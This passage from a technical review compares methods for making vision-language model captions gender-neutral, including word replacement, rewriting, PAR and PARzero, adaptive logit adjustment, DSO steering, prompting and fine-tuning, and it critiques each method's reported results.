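A word list also can't be used to tell whether a photo shows the person's gender. Using neutral words only for ambiguous images requires a method that examines the image, such as the threshold in BioPro. But the same threshold could determine when to replace words in the finished caption, so this is more a reason to select which images get neutral words than a reason to use steering.

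Even a caption without gendered words can hint at gender. Smith and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an image's gender label from captions whose gendered words had been replaced with neutral ones. Given one caption from each group, it would rank the pair correctly about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The remaining words still describe the scene, and in COCO men are overrepresented in skateboarding photos and women in kitchen photos. Steering that preserved the rest of the caption would leave the same clues.

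### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can correct grammar that substituting words from a list would break. *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026* (Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to make sentences gender-inclusive, for example by changing "fireman" to "firefighter". The team fine-tuned (further trained) a model using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. A language model graded the results under human supervision. The system scored 80% on each of three criteria: removing assumptions about gender, using neutral terms, and preserving quality and meaning. It came third out of nine teams.

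These scores are for English sentences, not captions, and they don't measure how many gendered words remained. They do suggest that rewriting introduces some errors. A rewriting model also adds a second computation for every caption, and it can change details that a word list would leave alone. Masking the words for people and then comparing the captions would be as useful here as it is for steering.

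Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan used steering for another part of the competition, which asked for replies to sexist statements. They added a vector at layer 16 of a small Gemma model and sorted 47 outputs by hand into types of failure. In 25 cases, the main problem was that the output changed the original statement more than necessary. Every output began with "People of all gender identities", and "Girls are bad at science" became a statement about excelling "in STEM fields". That is a reasonable reply to a sexist claim but a poor minimal edit, so the count depends partly on the standard they chose. In a few cases, steering ran several words together without spaces.

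### Removing one direction at every layer

Ratzlaff and colleagues' methods, PAR and PARzero, remove one direction from the model's hidden states. To find the direction for gender, PAR uses two sets of examples. One has 256 generated images of people, each with the question "What is the gender of the person in the image". The other has 256 images with ordinary instructions and no mention of gender or similar attributes. The method averages the hidden states at layer 18 for each set, subtracts the ordinary average from the gender average, and scales the difference to length 1. If a is the result, the hidden state h at every layer becomes

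h' = h − (a·h)a.

Because the gender set includes both men and women, the direction a should represent mentioning gender at all rather than the difference between male and female. Removing it could make both "man" and "woman" less likely, which a vector from male to female can't do. But the sets also differ in their images and questions, so the direction may include other things, such as a tendency to give short answers about a person. Removing it at every layer also assumes that a direction found at layer 18 has a similar meaning at other layers.

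PARzero needs no example images. It computes a new direction for each photo.

1. Ask the model about gender and save its hidden state at layer 18.
2. Find a small change to the visual tokens that makes words on a gender list more likely. If u stands for the visual tokens, the change is u' = u + ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient of a function of the word scores and ε sets the size of the step.
3. Run the model with u' and subtract the old hidden state from the new one.
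4. Scale the difference to length 1 and remove that direction at every layer while the model answers the real prompt.

The paper's figure and its printed formula describe the function in step 2 differently, so anyone reproducing the method should test both versions.

Ratzlaff and colleagues tested the methods on LLaVA-1.5 and Llama-3.2 with five open-ended prompts, including requests for a detailed description, a story and a list of keywords. The images came from COCO, from FACET (32,000 annotated photos of people) and from SocialCounterfactuals, whose synthetic images differ only in attributes such as race and gender. The table shows gender mentions per 1,000 responses, counted in two ways. The first uses a list of gendered words, checked by hand against the words that follow them, and the second uses GPT-4o.

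| Model | Images | Word list: unsteered | PAR | PARzero | GPT-4o: unsteered | PAR | PARzero |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5 | COCO | 617 | 537 | 598 | 2,689 | 2,269 | 2,672 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FACET | 439 | 282 | 421 | 1,095 | 949 | 1,117 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | SocialCounterfactuals | 358 | 483 | 343 | 1,103 | 842 | 945 |
| Llama-3.2 | COCO | 607 | 329 | 670 | 3,396 | 3,589 | 3,801 |
| Llama-3.2 | FACET | 329 | 120 | 337 | 2,169 | 2,800 | 1,872 |
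| Llama-3.2 | SocialCounterfactuals | 233 | 130 | 190 | 1,641 | 1,564 | 1,312 |

For gender, Ratzlaff and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that both methods reduce mentions in both models across all three datasets. With PAR, both counts fell in only three of the six rows. In LLaVA on COCO, the counts fell by 13% and 16%, so most of the gendered language remained. In Llama on COCO, the word count fell by almost half while GPT-4o's count rose slightly. GPT-4o's count also includes pronouns, so PAR may have removed words such as "man" without removing "he" and "his". PARzero's effects were mostly small, and both counts rose in Llama on COCO.

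In the earlier results, PAR often made LLaVA mention a person's job less in its descriptions, but a more direct test suggests that the model can still identify the job when asked. Ratzlaff and colleagues asked for the person's occupation in FACET photos and scored the answers by how similar their words were to the correct label. With gender steering by PAR, the average similarity rose from 0.474 to 0.477 in LLaVA and from 0.504 to 0.517 in Llama. With PARzero, it was 0.473 in LLaVA but fell to 0.464 in Llama.

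Steering can also change other details. In one published example, LLaVA described "a young man" on a boat in a white shirt before steering, and a "tan-skinned person" in a black tank top after steering with PARzero. At least one description of the clothes is probably wrong. But the responses involve random sampling, and a small change early on can lead to a very different text, so this example alone doesn't show that steering makes descriptions less accurate. Sun and colleagues argue that removing whole directions damages the abilities of vision-language models, so their method rotates the hidden states instead.

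### Changing word scores instead of hidden states

In *Adaptive Logit Adjustment for Debiasing Multimodal Language Models*, Jung, Chai and Wang (2026) change the scores from which the model picks its next token and leave the hidden states alone. This avoids the timing problem in steering, because the program can check the most likely token before deciding whether to intervene.

Each token t has a stored value β(t) between −1 and 1 for how strongly it suggests a gender. If the most likely token has a value close to zero, the program accepts it. Otherwise, a small classifier estimates the gender expressed by the text so far, including that token, as a number α between −1 and 1. In the neutral version of the method, the score z(t) then becomes

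z'(t) = z(t) − λ|α||β(t)|,

where λ sets the strength. In the earlier invented example, "man" scores 12 and "person" 11. If α = 0.8, β = 0.9 for "man" and 0 for "person", and λ = 2, then "man" loses 1.44 points and "person" wins. Tokens with β = 0, such as most words for colours and objects, keep their scores.

Another version adds a second classifier that estimates the gender of the person in the image as a number s between −1 and 1. This version changes each score by −λ(α − s)β(t), which moves the text towards the estimated gender. When the classifier is uncertain, s is close to 0 and the correction favours neutral wording. On a set of face photos, the classifiers were right 96% of the time with LLaVA's image encoder and 93% with PaliGemma's, and s was close to 0 in about 80% of their mistakes. Jung and colleagues take this as evidence that confident mistakes are rare, though face photos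 are an easier test than COCO scenes.

The error score combines the overall rate of wrong gender words with the gap between women and men. A lower score is better, and neutral wording counts as correct. The prompt in the comparison included the gender that the image classifier had predicted.

| Model | Images | Unedited | Neutral version | Image version | Prompt |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP-CAP | COCO | 2.91 | 2.42 | 2.34 | – |
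| BLIP | COCO | 2.52 | 1.69 | 2.30 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FACET | 6.91 | 5.96 | 6.71 | 12.75 |
| PaliGemma | FACET | 5.72 | 3.50 | 5.24 | 7.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | FACET | 2.11 | 0.03 | 1.94 | 3.56 |

Both versions reduced the score in every model, but several changes are small compared with the reported uncertainty. In CLIP-CAP, for example, the unedited score is 2.91 ± 0.59. Caption quality on COCO hardly changed. With the neutral version, the METEOR score fell from 34.51 to 34.47 in CLIP-CAP and from 25.84 to 25.56 in BLIP. To calculate METEOR, Jung and colleagues compared each caption with both the original human captions and neutral versions of them, which removes most of the penalty for writing "person". This method would also suit other evaluations of neutral captions.

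The results don't show how many gendered words became neutral, so they can't be compared with Khayatan and colleagues' conversion counts. The published captions vary in quality. The neutral version changed "a woman sitting on the sidewalk talking on her cell" to "a person sitting on the sidewalk talking on a cell", which is nearly ideal. But it also described a baby with a stuffed animal "in it's arms" and changed "a man cutting up a piece of meat" to "a woman", which can happen because lowering the score of one gendered word doesn't ensure that the model will choose a neutral one instead.

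The method added 1.2% to the time per response in Jung and colleagues' test. They left Ratzlaff and colleagues' steering out of the comparison because they lacked the computing resources to calculate gradients through the whole model. That is a fair reason to exclude PARzero, but they could have included PAR, which needs no gradients.

### Asking the model for neutral wording

Prompting needs the fewest resources of the alternatives. Like rewriting, it is also one of the few that work with commercial models whose hidden states users can't access. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, prompting reduced gendered words even for images where gender was visible.

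Jung and colleagues found that their prompt made errors more common, even in a Qwen model that follows instructions well. They suggest that the prompt presented an uncertain prediction as fact, so a "male" prediction with only 51% confidence still led the model to write "man". This explanation is convincing for their prompt, but the result is weak evidence against prompting in general, because a plain request to use "person" doesn't require guessing gender.

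Ratzlaff and colleagues tested two prompts that ask the model to revise its own response and remove bias. One of them asks it to explain the bias first. For Llama on COCO, GPT-4o's count of gender mentions fell from 3,396 per 1,000 responses to 1,180 with the simpler prompt and 488 with the explanation, while the word-list count rose from 607 to 856 and 1,663 respectively. The two counts can't both be good measures of the same change, and without the responses it is unclear which to trust. GPT-4o's counts for Llama with these prompts are also the same on FACET as on SocialCounterfactuals for age, gender and race, which suggests a copying error in the published table.

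### Training the steering itself

Direct Steering Optimization (DSO) learns its changes to the hidden states instead of computing them from averages. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, developed it mainly at Apple, and a version appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. It acts on the outputs of the rescaling steps inside the language model. If hᵢ is one number in such an output, it becomes

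hᵢ' = hᵢ + λ(aᵢhᵢ + bᵢ).

Training determines aᵢ and bᵢ, and the user sets the strength λ between 0 (no change) and 1. The method therefore adjusts each number by a different amount, which depends partly on the number's current value.

The training data are 600 pairs of photos, each showing a man and a woman with the same occupation. An unbiased model asked "Who is the doctor?" should choose each person half the time. If the model currently chooses the man more often, it receives a reward of −1 for choosing him and +1 for choosing the woman, which pushes its choices towards an even split. To limit side effects, training also penalises the total size of the adjustments, which keeps many of them at or near zero, and limits how far the model's output probabilities can move from their original values.

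To measure bias, the researchers calculated the difference between the shares of answers that fit the stereotype and go against it for each occupation, then averaged the absolute differences. They measured accuracy on pairs where only one person had the named occupation, and general ability on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images. The table shows the effect of full strength (λ = 1), in percentages.

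| Model | Bias before | After | Accuracy before | After | MMMU before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.7 | 15.9 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 41.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8 | 8.7 | 96.5 | 80.0 | 46.0 | 37.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.9 | 10.7 | 92.4 | 82.8 | 40.2 | 39.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.5 | 15.0 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 30.2 | 23.4 | 94.8 | 88.0 | 37.0 | 36.6 |

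The loss in performance varies widely between models. Gemma-3-12B lost nothing measurable, while the larger Qwen model lost more than 16 points of accuracy. Adjusting the steering strength, λ, helps in such cases. At λ = 0.2, the same Qwen model's bias still fell to 15.4%, with accuracy at 95.7% and MMMU at 44.9%. Apple's *DSO* code lets users change λ without retraining and keep only the strongest adjustments. In one test, adjusting 60% of the available values reduced bias almost as much as adjusting all of them, and involved less than 0.005% of the model's parameters.

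A vector from contrastive activation addition, which resembles coarse steering, increased bias in four of the five models. In Gemma-3-12B, it reduced the overall preference for stereotyped answers from 18.3% to 8.2% but raised the average bias per occupation from 26.5% to 30.9%. The overall figure hides this increase because an excess of male doctors, which fits the stereotype, and an excess of male nurses, which goes against it, cancel out. One fixed shift can't correct both, which is similar to the problem of moving "man" and "woman" to the same neutral word.

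DSO's results concern choices between people, but a captioning model that split evenly between "man" and "woman" on ambiguous images would still be guessing. DSO's code accepts other reward functions, so one could reward neutral words on ambiguous images, accurate gendered words on explicit ones, and unchanged descriptions of everything else. That would train the model on the actual goal, unlike the methods based on averages, but it would need labelled images and a reliable way to detect lost details.

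### Fine-tuning the model

Girrbach and colleagues measured bias in 22 models but tried to reduce it in only five. They showed each model photos of men and women and asked whether the person had a certain trait or skill, or would suit a certain occupation. The photos didn't contain the answer. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a trait counted as biased if the probability of "yes" differed significantly between men and women.

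Most of the methods trained the model to give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each. Full fine-tuning changed all the weights in the language model's layers. Prompt tuning learned 20 vectors to insert before the prompt, and pruning removed parts of the network that contributed to bias but did little for general performance. The researchers also tried written instructions not to judge people by their appearance. The table shows the average share of biased items in the five models and the relative change on two general benchmarks.

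| Method | Traits (%) | Skills (%) | Occupations (%) | MMBench change (%) | MME change (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86 | 48 | 56 | – | – |
| Written instructions | 80 | 40 | 41 | −10.9 | −2.5 |
| Prompt tuning | 14 | 2 | 15 | −59.2 | −57.0 |
| Pruning (10%) | 54 | 40 | 33 | −35.4 | −16.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 38 | 18 | 29 | −24.0 | −17.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 56 | 22 | 38 | −9.6 | −13.6 |

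Girrbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning offers the best trade-off, with LoRA as the more cautious choice. This is reasonable for the methods they tested, but they didn't compare fine-tuning with steering. The averages also don't show that fine-tuning increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased of the five models, while almost eliminating bias about skills and occupations in InternVL2-8B. A model with little bias may therefore be better left unchanged.

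For captions, the training target would have to change, since training a model to give "yes" and "no" equal probability doesn't teach it to write "person". The training data could be made by using a word list to replace the gendered words in COCO's human captions, then correcting the grammar. For someone who always wants neutral captions, fine-tuning on this data may be simpler than steering at every token, although it could reduce the model's other abilities.

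Monteiro Paes and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their comparison because users can't adjust its strength while the model runs. This is less true of LoRA because, as Girrbach and colleagues point out, users can at least switch the added weights off. Steering therefore has a smaller advantage in flexibility over LoRA than over full fine-tuning.

The table below lists the methods without ranking them, because they were tested on tasks too different for their scores to be comparable.

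| Method | What it needs | What it changes | Test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | A word list | Listed words only | Neutral search phrases from COCO captions |
| Rewriting with a fine-tuned model | Example sentence pairs and a second model | Potentially the whole sentence | Gender-inclusive English sentences |
| Prompting | Access to the prompt | Potentially the whole response | Captions, open-ended descriptions and questions about people |
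| Fine-grained steering | Hidden states and sorted captions | Hidden states at one layer, with a vector for each gendered concept | Gendered terms in COCO captions |
| BioPro | Internal representations and paired images | Gender directions, for images below a threshold | Captions of ambiguous and explicit COCO images |
| PAR | Hidden states and two sets of examples | One direction at every layer | Open-ended responses about people |
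| PARzero | Hidden states, gradients and a word list | One direction at every layer, computed for each image | Open-ended responses about people |
| Adaptive Logit Adjustment | Word scores and classifiers | Scores of gender-related words, when one is about to appear | COCO captions and descriptions of FACET photos |
| DSO | Hidden states and reinforcement learning | Selected numbers throughout the language model | Choices between two people |
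| Fine-tuning | Model weights and training data | All the language model's layers, or a small set of added weights | Questions about traits, skills and occupations |
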